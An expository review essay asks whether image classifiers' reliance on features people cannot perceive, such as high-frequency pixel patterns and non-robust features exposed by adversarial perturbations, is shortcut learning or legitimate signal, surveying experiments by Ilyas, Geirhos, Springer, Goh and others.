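# Are Predictive Features That People Cannot Perceive Shortcuts or Legitimate Signal?

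## Features, shortcuts and the question in dispute

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, such as "cow" and "camel". A learning algorithm works out the program's rules from thousands or millions of photographs that people have labelled, and the patterns it finds may not be the ones a person would use. People cannot see some of these patterns, and researchers disagree about whether a classifier that relies on them is flawed.

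*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example of a predictive signal that people can barely see. The researchers took pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, removed the broad shapes and patches of colour, and kept only the finest variation between neighbouring pixels. They had to rescale the pixel values to make the remaining patterns visible in print. A classifier trained on these stripped pictures named the right category for more than half of those in the test set, compared with about one in a thousand for guessing.

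Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, list high-frequency patterns "almost invisible to the human eye" as an example of shortcut features, which are cues that give a model good scores on familiar data but fail elsewhere. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat such patterns as real evidence. They write that a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Both groups accept that the patterns are predictive, but they disagree about what to call a model's use of them and whether to discourage it.

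### How training picks its evidence

A simple classifier labels each image as a cow ($y=+1$) or a camel ($y=-1$) based on its features. A *feature* is any function that turns an image $x$ into a number $f(x)$, such as how furry the image is, how green its lower half is, or how strongly it shows some pixel pattern that nobody has a name for. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive. To set the weights, the training algorithm runs through labelled examples, measures the classifier's error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

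The simplest such loss, which Ilyas and colleagues use to make the point, is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

where $w_f$ is the weight on feature $f$, $b$ is a constant and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. Raise $w_f$ slightly and the loss falls by $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$ times the increase. So each training step moves a feature's weight in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$, which is the feature's correlation with the label once all features are on a common scale. No other property of the feature appears in the formula. If furriness and an invisible pixel pattern both have a correlation of 0.3, both get the same push. A feature that correlates with the correct label on some body of data is a *useful feature* for that data, whether or not anybody can see it.

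Modern networks learn their own features, and their losses are more elaborate, but an ordinary loss still scores only the network's answers and averages those scores over all the examples. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that when an easy cue accompanies the label most of the time, training favours that cue because the exceptions are too few to raise the average loss much.

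The textbook case is a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them. Suppose 95 of every 100 cow photographs in a training set show pasture. A rule that detects grass gets those 95 right without any information about cows, and the five cows on beaches have little effect on its average accuracy. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the result with a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

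### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Developers usually set aside a random share of the labelled images before training and score the classifier on those. This is an *in-distribution test* (often written i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed") because the new images come from the same source and were collected in the same way. It can detect overfitting, where a classifier has memorised the quirks of individual training images, but not reliance on grass, because the cows in the held-out images stand on grass too. Detecting that reliance requires an *out-of-distribution test* (o.o.d.), which uses images that differ systematically from the training data. The test imitates a *distribution shift*, a change between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

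In 2018, Beery and colleagues ran both tests on pictures from motion-triggered cameras that biologists had left at 20 places in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from some of these places misidentified 19% of the animals in new pictures from the same places and 41% in pictures from the other places, although the region and the mix of species were much the same. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. Because a gap remained, the wider scenery cannot fully explain it. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that such systems still tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals.

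Misleading cues also affect general-purpose models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 questions about real images in which the background, a nearby object or some other cue suggests a wrong answer. The best of 15 vision-language models, systems that answer questions about pictures, got 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The researchers had picked the questions from the errors of one of those models, which lowers the scores. Still, the same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

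### Perturbations and frequencies

Grass is easy to spot once somebody thinks to look for it. To find cues that nobody can spot, researchers lean on two tools.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, computed to change a classifier's answer. Typically, an attacker calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the classifier's error, then shifts each pixel slightly in that direction. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier puts it in a different category. A *non-robust feature* is a useful feature whose link to the label such a change can destroy or reverse. *Adversarial training* uses images perturbed to be as misleading as possible, which makes the classifier rely less on these features.

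The *high-frequency component* of an image consists of rapid changes between nearby pixels, such as grain, fine texture and sharp edges. The low-frequency component consists of gradual changes, such as a sky shading from blue to white. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. A filter then deletes the waves on one side of a chosen cutoff, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into a picture. A filter of this kind produced Yin's stripped photographs.

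Their experiment trained classifiers only on fine detail, so it shows that the information is there but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the ordinary case by comparing a normally trained classifier with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the normal classifier was right on 10% of these, and filtering out the high frequencies reduced its accuracy on that group from 100% to 23.7%. Some fall was inevitable, because the group was selected for the normal classifier's successes and probably contains many close calls. But a milder filter lowered its accuracy by only 15 points on the photographs that both classifiers had got right. Only the adversarially trained classifier was right on another 4% of the photographs, and filtering corrected nearly a third of the normal classifier's answers there,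 which suggests that fine detail can also mislead it.

It is less clear how useful the signal is by itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on the high-frequency part of small photographs in ten categories and tested them on the unfiltered photographs. The classifiers scored between 9% and 20%, where chance is 10%. Yin's classifiers did well, but they were tested on filtered images, which is easier.

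Shortcuts can also be low-frequency features. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images in which fine, high-frequency texture carries much of the relevant information, such as tissue slides and textiles. The classifiers relied on broad shading and camera effects, and removing the lowest frequencies raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10%.

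### Two words without a settled meaning

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field "still lacks a unified, formal definition of shortcut features". They identify three definitions in use. The first defines a shortcut as a feature that predicts well in-distribution but fails under distribution shift, the second as a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and the third as a feature that an adversarial perturbation can break. The third would settle the dispute by definition, because it would make every non-robust feature a shortcut.

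Researchers define "spurious", which many authors use interchangeably with "shortcut", just as inconsistently. In their opening pages, Ye and colleagues describe spurious correlations as non-causal, based on "non-essential" features, and prone to change when real-world data shift. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer during training but not in deployment. Zhang and colleagues use the name "Spurious Set" for the photographs that only their normal classifier got right, even though no conditions had changed.

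These descriptions don't always apply together. Bell and Wang (2026) give the tides as an example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is stable and would predict tides quite well.

Bell and Wang studied what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious". They searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available text. They drew 200 of these at random, removed the irrelevant and low-quality ones, and added 16 much-cited works from the bibliographies of the remaining 49. Both authors coded these 65 papers independently, then met to agree on a codebook. With a research assistant,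 they screened the other 513 papers and applied the codebook to the 222 they kept, for a total of 287. They grouped researchers' reasons for objecting to a correlation into four "pragmatic frames".

| Frame | A model should use correlations that... | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
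| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| (Causal definition) | reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

A paper can fall under several frames, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last share is striking because the causal sense is the standard one in statistics. The counts need care because they often record how authors motivate their work, which is looser than how they would define a term if asked. The search terms also favour people who already regard such cues as faults, since a researcher who thinks an invisible pattern is good evidence has less reason to write "spurious" or "shortcut".

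### Where the frames part company

The choice of frame hardly matters for the cow on grass. Grass fails on relevance because it is not part of a cow, and on generalizability because cows can also appear on beaches. People do use context, and Geirhos and colleagues note that they react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, but missing context affects them much less than it does a network. Harm depends on the use, though a farm camera that lost track of animals off the pasture would cause some. Because the frames agree so closely on cases like this, researchers can do much of their work without saying which one they mean.

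The criteria of human-likeness and relevance can give different results for cues that people cannot perceive. Two such cues are the texture of an animal's coat at a scale too fine to see and the trace that a camera or compression program leaves in the pixels. Neither is human-like, since no person would use it, but only the coat texture is relevant, because it belongs to the animal.

Whether frequency patterns and camera traces generalise depends on the data, so generalisability gives no fixed answer on whether either is a shortcut. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a classifier to recognise a category. These patterns are hard to find by visual inspection, and most of them corresponded to texture. Reliance on them was associated with good results on out-of-distribution tests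 that preserved texture, and with poor results on sketches and other artistic renditions. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that networks record camera traces even when people cannot see them, and that the traces help or hurt recognition depending on how they line up with the categories.

Using non-robust features can also do harm, and so can suppressing them, most obviously in medicine. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared normal and adversarially trained classifiers on tissue images. The normal classifier, which was free to use non-robust features, was more accurate on in-distribution images (89% against 76%) but less accurate once the researchers degraded the images with blur, noise and similar corruptions (25% against 46%). Which classifier would give a clinic more correct diagnoses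 therefore depends on whether the clinic's images change. The researchers find it hard to say whether developers should encourage or suppress such features, and think it depends on the setting. Human-likeness is not much help as a criterion here because, as Geirhos and colleagues themselves acknowledge, the aim in medicine may be to do better than people.

How to judge the case of the stripped photographs therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether to define a shortcut by its failure when conditions change, its distance from human perception, or the way the correlation arose. The second is what happens to *human oversight* (people's ability to check, understand, correct or stop a system's decisions) when a system is right for reasons that nobody can see.

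## What makes a feature imperceptible to people

A feature is *imperceptible* if people cannot tell its value by looking at the image. This can happen for several unrelated reasons, and papers on adversarial perturbations tend to use the same word for all of them. The reason matters because a better screen would make only some of these features perceptible.

The simplest reason is that the signal is too faint to see. In the best-known adversarial example, a tiny perturbation makes a classifier label a photograph of a panda "gibbon". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that this perturbation is smaller than the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, add that such changes are often too small to alter any pixel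 on a monitor, so the display may lose them before they reach the eye.

Other signals become visible once someone amplifies them, as Yin and colleagues did with the fine detail in their stripped photographs. But people may still not make sense of what they see. According to Elsayed and colleagues, people find no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even after magnification.

People can also fail to notice or use a pattern that is visible to them. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that current networks often rely on features that "humans can see but ignore". They cite an experiment in which researchers marked each category in a set of small photographs with a single telltale pixel. The networks learned to classify by that pixel and did not use the rest of the picture.

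Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured something similar for ordinary photographs. They added noise to one band of frequencies at a time and had 14 people and 76 networks classify the object. If noise in a band disrupts recognition, the viewer needs that band. People relied on a band one octave wide, in which the highest frequency is double the lowest. The networks' band was two to four times as wide, so noise at some frequencies impaired the networks' recognition but not people's. Part of what networks use may therefore be detail that people can see but don't use when they name objects.

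Clues spread too thinly across the pixels for anyone to add up by eye also need analysis, as do features that are merely easy to disturb.

### Adding up faint clues

Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each number averages +0.01 in images of one class and −0.01 in images of the other, and that it varies around that average independently of the rest, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A guess based on the sign of a single number is right 50.4% of the time. Now add up $n$ of the numbers and guess from the sign of the total. The class signal in the total grows with $n$, but the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so

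$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\big(0.01\sqrt{n}\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A hundred numbers give 54%, ten thousand give 84%, and all 150,528 give about 99.99%.

In this version one class is very slightly brighter than the other, which a careful observer might conceivably notice. The two classes can be made equally bright if half the numbers tend to be slightly higher in one class and the other half slightly lower, in an arbitrary fixed arrangement. A program that has learned the arrangement can flip the signs of the lower half and add as before, but a person would have to remember 150,528 signs to do the same.

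Shifting every number by 0.02 towards the other class reverses the same feature, because the average changes from +0.01 to −0.01. The total then indicates the wrong class about 99.99% of the time, although each number has moved by only a fiftieth of its normal variation.

Neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, so their random variations cancel less well than independent ones would. If every pair of numbers had a correlation of 0.001, the accuracy of the plain total would fall from 99.99% to about 62%. The mixed arrangement would avoid this drop, because the variation that all the numbers share cancels between those that lean up and those that lean down. Correlations in photographs are much less uniform, so the calculation shows what thinly spread clues could do but doesn't measure how much they contribute to any actual classifier.

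### Easy to disturb is not the same as hard to see

The summed feature is both non-robust and imperceptible, but these are separate properties. A cat's whiskers, for example, are visible to anyone but non-robust. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) lists whiskers among the small patterns that can predict a category well. They are only a few thin lines, so a little retouching removes them.

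Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that people's recognition of whole animals can be just as easy to disturb. They used networks to compute changes of limited overall size to photographs. Online participants saw each changed photograph for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine animal categories. Changes computed with an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original category, while changes of the same size computed with an ordinary network hardly affected the answers. So people, too, rely on visible features that a limited change can reverse.

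A feature is robust or non-robust only relative to a permitted change, and the permitted change may be visible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest cap in that experiment allowed a typical change of about 20 grey levels out of 255 per value. This cap was ten times the one used in training.

Standard caps on pixel changes still allow changes that people can spot. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey of 330 people, who each judged whether 50 bird pictures had been tampered with. They did poorly when no pixel had changed by more than one or two grey levels. At four levels they identified the altered pictures more often than not, and at eight, a common setting in robustness research, they did so more than 80% of the time. These participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, so casual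 viewers would probably miss more. *RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not call its perturbations imperceptible, because neither a cap on pixel changes nor a computed image distance measures what people can see. *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for testing attacks on human viewers, has people rate how heavily modified an image looks instead of answering yes or no, which suits perceptibility because it is a matter of degree.

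It is easy to construct the opposite case, a robust feature that nobody can perceive. Suppose every image is black and white static, and a fixed list randomly pairs each pixel in the left half with one in the right half. In one class the two pixels in each pair always match, and in the other they always differ. Every pixel is visible, but nobody could tell the classes apart by looking. A program with the list could do so immediately. It would still work if each pixel were lightened or darkened by a few grey levels, because black pixels would still be easy to distinguish from white ones.

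There is less direct evidence for trained networks, but making a network robust does not by itself make it sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained classifiers disagreed. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty participants chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their individual answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched those answers at least 85% of the time.

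That is a worst case, since the pictures were made to exploit the weaknesses of these classifiers. But Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures all contained visible, object-like forms, so the disagreement is about how to classify the forms, not whether people can see them.

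### Invisible changes that act on visible features

Springer and colleagues argue that an imperceptible perturbation can change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" even if the classifier had not relied on anything imperceptible. Suppose one of the network's features responds to whiskers. Its output is high for photographs with whiskers, but it is computed from thousands of pixel values and shifts slightly with each of them. An adversarial perturbation aimed at this feature looks like noise and leaves the whiskers in place, but it lowers the output. The perturbation shows which changes the feature is sensitive to, and these may be quite different from what normally activates it.

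They call this relationship entanglement, and they tested for it with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first trained a classifier on data built so that only non-robust features predicted the labels. Using a method from Ilyas and colleagues, they perturbed each photograph until a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen label, then treated that label as correct when training the new classifier. They then built test images in which only robust features were informative. For each one, they altered an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it matched that of the original test photograph.

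If non-robust features were unrelated to robust patterns, the classifier should have scored no better on these images than the 10% expected from guessing. It scored 21% to 23%. On a nine-category version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, it scored 24% to 31%.

The relabelled training photographs might still have contained weak robust clues to their new labels. In a stricter version, Springer and colleagues arranged the labels so that robust features pointed to the wrong category. The scores fell to between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10 and between 22% and 24% on the ImageNet pictures. This test is harsh because the robust features now lower the score, but the CIFAR-10 scores are barely above chance. The experiments make it likely that some non-robust features occur alongside patterns people can see. They don't measure what share do, and others may still reflect quirks of the data.

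### How people respond to adversarial images

If people can pick up some of the same signals as neural networks, perturbing a picture should shift their answers. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with a hard task. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashing patterns, and then chose between two categories such as cat and dog. The researchers computed the perturbations from ten networks together, after blurring the images roughly as the eye does. They allowed changes of 32 grey levels, which people could notice.

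People made more errors on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so the amount of noise alone cannot explain the difference. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a gap of 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment of this design. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted animal more often than chance.

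The result is limited evidence about imperceptible features because the perturbations were visible. They may also have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to identify it. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog task, the error rate was still 13.5%, compared with 8.9% with the upside-down perturbation. Hidden parts are a less plausible explanation in the aeroplane condition, because no part of an aeroplane would help people choose between cat and dog. Dujmović and colleagues accept the effect but stress that it is small compared with the networks' confident errors.

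Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess what label a machine had given to a strange picture. Their eight experiments used abstract patterns, coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise and oddly textured objects. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who beat chance, which was high. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often participants picked the machine's label.

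| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
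| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the tasks with 48 labels. A participant who matched the machine on just 2 of 48 pictures counted as above chance, and 45% of participants would have done that well without seeing the pictures. Agreement of 10% is still nearly five times the chance rate and needs an explanation.

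Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people who agreed with a network's labels were making educated guesses. For example, one pattern that a network had labelled "volcano" contains a bright orange curve, which could lead a person to choose "volcano" over a random label. They therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Over ten pictures tested this way, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% with random alternatives and 25% expected by chance. They also generated their own pictures of static, and people did not agree with the network more than chance would predict on any of them.

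The dispute is mostly about interpretation, since nearly everything in these experiments was visible. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anybody could find the gibbon in the panda picture, but they attribute this to the limits of eyes and screens rather than to a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which people can see clearly.

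Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to testing subtle signals. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit, and allowed changes of only 2 to 16 grey levels. In the most informative experiment, with 389 participants, both versions showed the same object, such as an omelette, that was neither a cat nor a truck. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People tended to choose the first when asked which looked more like a cat, and the second when asked which looked more like a truck. A preference for the sharper picture could not produce that reversal, although it might have contributed to the results of a companion experiment that asked, for instance, which of two versions of a cat picture looked more like a cat.

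The effect on people was small. With changes of 2 grey levels, they chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. The question was also odd, and participants may have understood it in different ways. The result shows that some information from the perturbation affects people's choices, but not that any of them could have said what the difference was.

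Whether a signal like this counts as imperceptible depends partly on convention. Vision researchers often set the threshold at 75% correct in a two-way choice, and by that standard the signal is imperceptible. But weak signals add up across people as they do across pixels. If each of 2,500 people independently had a 52% chance of choosing the targeted picture, the majority would choose it about 98% of the time. Real people's errors are correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

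### Imperceptible to whom

These results suggest that imperceptibility depends on the viewer as well as the image, though some perceptual limits are easier to overcome than others. The evidence on viewing time is mixed. Elsayed and colleagues needed brief exposures to get their effect, probably because a longer look gives people more evidence for the true category. Gaziv and colleagues found that their results hardly changed as viewing time increased from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and Veerabadran and colleagues set no time limit.

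Practice can help people perceive a feature. In Zhou and Firestone's static experiment, accuracy rose from the first trial to the last. They interpreted this as learning, but all eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could also have worked by elimination. Better evidence comes from medicine, where people have learned to identify a patient's sex from photographs of the retina.

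Perception also varies between species and between individuals. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated ambiguous pictures, such as a cross between a bird and a monkey, that people label differently. Tuning a network to one person's answers raised its accuracy by about 2%, and the study used such differences to design pictures meant to steer a particular person's choice. The gain is small, and it concerns how people label pictures more than what they can see.

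Instruments make the largest difference to what people can perceive. Rescaling the pixel values brought out the detail in Yin's photographs, and a finer display could show differences in brightness that an ordinary monitor can't. Neither would help with the 150,528 faint clues, because amplifying the signal would amplify the random variation too. A program could add up the clues and print the total, but people would then be reading the feature's value from the program rather than seeing it in the picture.

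## Evidence that imperceptible features predict new data

A classifier can overfit to quirks of its training images, so a pattern that people cannot see may fail to predict the labels of new images. The dispute over whether such patterns are shortcuts or legitimate signal matters only if some of them do predict those labels. Ilyas and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that some do, and later researchers have checked and reinterpreted it.

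### Useful and robustly useful features

Their definitions apply to two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and to features on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature $f$ is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

The larger $\rho$ is, the more closely the feature follows the label. The feature is *γ-robustly useful* if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

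Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes an attacker may make to the image $x$, and "inf" (infimum) means that the attacker picks the most damaging one. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with a $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$, so on average the attacker can make it point to the wrong class. According to Mouton and colleagues, such features generally look like noise when isolated in an image.

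Suppose a program takes two measurements of each image. The first averages +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. On the common scale, their correlations with the label are 0.89 and 0.71, so the first is the better predictor. Its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the second. If an attacker shifts each measurement by 0.04, the first correlation becomes −0.89, while the second falls only to 0.68.

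The attacker's limit is an absolute amount, but a feature's usefulness depends on how far apart the classes are relative to normal variation. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for classes that follow bell curves in many dimensions, where the mismatch between the two scales causes the vulnerability. Human vision matters in their experiments, which use changes too small for people to notice, but it isn't part of their definitions.

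### A training set with fewer non-robust features

The first experiment removes non-robust features from the training data. It uses a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Just before classifying a photograph, the network represents it as a list of numbers. For each training photograph, the researchers picked a second one at random and adjusted its pixels until its representation nearly matched that of the first, then gave it the first photograph's label. Any feature that the robust network does not use should keep its value from the second photograph, and so have no systematic link to the label. Springer and colleagues later made their test images in the same way.

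A new network trained normally on these images classified 85.4% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could perturb them slightly. A network trained normally on the original photographs gets 95.3% right without an attack and 4.5% with one. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a normally trained network in place of the robust one. The network trained on the resulting images got 87.7% right without an attack and 0.8% with one. Since the training method was the same each time, part of the vulnerability must come from the data.

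The cleaning was incomplete, though. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and attacked the resulting network with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel value. Under attack, it classified 2.0% of images correctly, while an adversarially trained network classified 61.6% correctly. Most of the successful attacks seemed to exploit predictive features, which suggests that the network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them. The experiment is also indirect, because it shows what happens when some non-robust features are removed but not how well those features predict by themselves.

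### Training sets that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests that directly. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains it by describing two ways a perturbation might work. The perturbation might exploit a network's sensitivity to something unrelated to the classes in real photographs, or it might flip a feature that helps the network classify those photographs. Another network should be able to learn something useful from the perturbations only in the second case.

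The procedure, which Springer and colleagues later borrowed, has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, for example of a cat, and choose a target class, for example "deer".
3. Perturb the photograph slightly so that the network answers "deer".
4. Put it in a new training set with the label "deer". A person looking at it sees a cat with the wrong label.
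5. Train a new network on this set alone, then test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

The perturbations were small. CIFAR-10 photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, and if the maximum allowed change were spread evenly, each colour value would shift by about 2 levels out of 255.

The researchers built one set with random targets and another with fixed targets. In the fixed set, each class's target is the next class on the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". They did the same with restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

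| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks were trained only on photographs whose labels a person would not accept, but they still classified many ordinary photographs correctly. So the perturbations must have contained information about the classes that also holds for new photographs.

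The scores for fixed targets are lower, but they are better evidence. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a single visible feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by only 0.1. The feature is robust because this shift cannot change its sign. If the labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them at first, but the perturbation pushes it towards the assigned label, so images labelled "cat" average 0.1 and images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network could learn this faint signal, and the resulting rule would work on ordinary photographs. Some of the accuracy with random targets might therefore come from visible features.

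With fixed targets, every cat is labeled "dog" and has a visible-feature value of about 0.9, while every dog is labeled "cat" and has a value of about −0.9. The visible feature now strongly predicts the wrong class. A network that learned to use it would misclassify ordinary photographs, so any accuracy above chance has to come from something else.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this by also scoring the network against the shifted labels. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, its answers matched the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class, the one suggested by the visible features, 16.2% of the time. They then rebuilt the fixed set, using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. A network trained on this version matched the true class only 5.8% of the time and the shifted class 65.5% of the time, so it had learned the visible features along with their false labels.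 In these experiments, networks ignored mislabeled visible features only when the perturbations were a good alternative.

The researchers also trained five network designs on the fixed set. The designs that then classified ordinary photographs more accurately were also the ones whose normally trained versions were fooled more often by adversarial images made for the original network. The researchers take this as a sign that different networks learn similar non-robust features from the same data.

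### Leakage, distillation and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies. Three of the comments offered other explanations for the results or limited their scope.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much visible features contribute. Goh took the ten provably robust features of a simple classifier trained on CIFAR-10, then trained a new classifier on the mislabelled sets using only those features. Chance is 10%, and the new classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs after training with random targets and 6.81% after training with fixed targets. Some robust information had therefore leaked into the random set, but there was no sign of this in the fixed set.

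The 23.5% is a lower bound, because more complex features might reveal further leakage. Goh compares it with an accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage accounts for at least a quarter of the improvement over chance (13.5 of 53.3 percentage points). Ilyas and colleagues got a similar number, 25.2%, in a control that used a robust network to build the random set. Engstrom and colleagues accept the point and reply that the risk of leakage was one of their main reasons for building the fixed set. Goh agrees that the fixed-target result is better supported and finds it plausible that non-robust features explain most of it.

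Eric Wallace suggested that the new network learns by *distillation*, meaning that it copies the first network. The first network determined every perturbation, so the mislabelled images may simply pass on what it had learned. Wallace also showed that networks can learn from other data with wrong labels. In one case, according to the reply, a moderately accurate network may have labelled a horse on a green background "frog", and a second network could learn from such mistakes to associate green with frogs.

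Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network cannot be copying the first one's internal settings, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They say the new network could be copying the first one's features, but that this is their own hypothesis. The copied features could predict the labels of new photographs only if the original features did too.

This answers the objection as far as predictive value is concerned, but it is weaker evidence that people cannot see the features. Anyone can see a green background, so in the frog example an ordinary visible feature passed from one network to another through labels that look wrong. The perturbations in the main experiment are hard to see, but some of the information they pass on may be about things that people can see.

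Preetum Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples contain no useful features, and built some to prove it. He perturbed photographs so that they fooled one network while several others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, still classified them correctly. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and found that networks trained on such images scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about chance or below. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial images scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The 33.4% is ten points below the original result of 43.7% but still far above chance.

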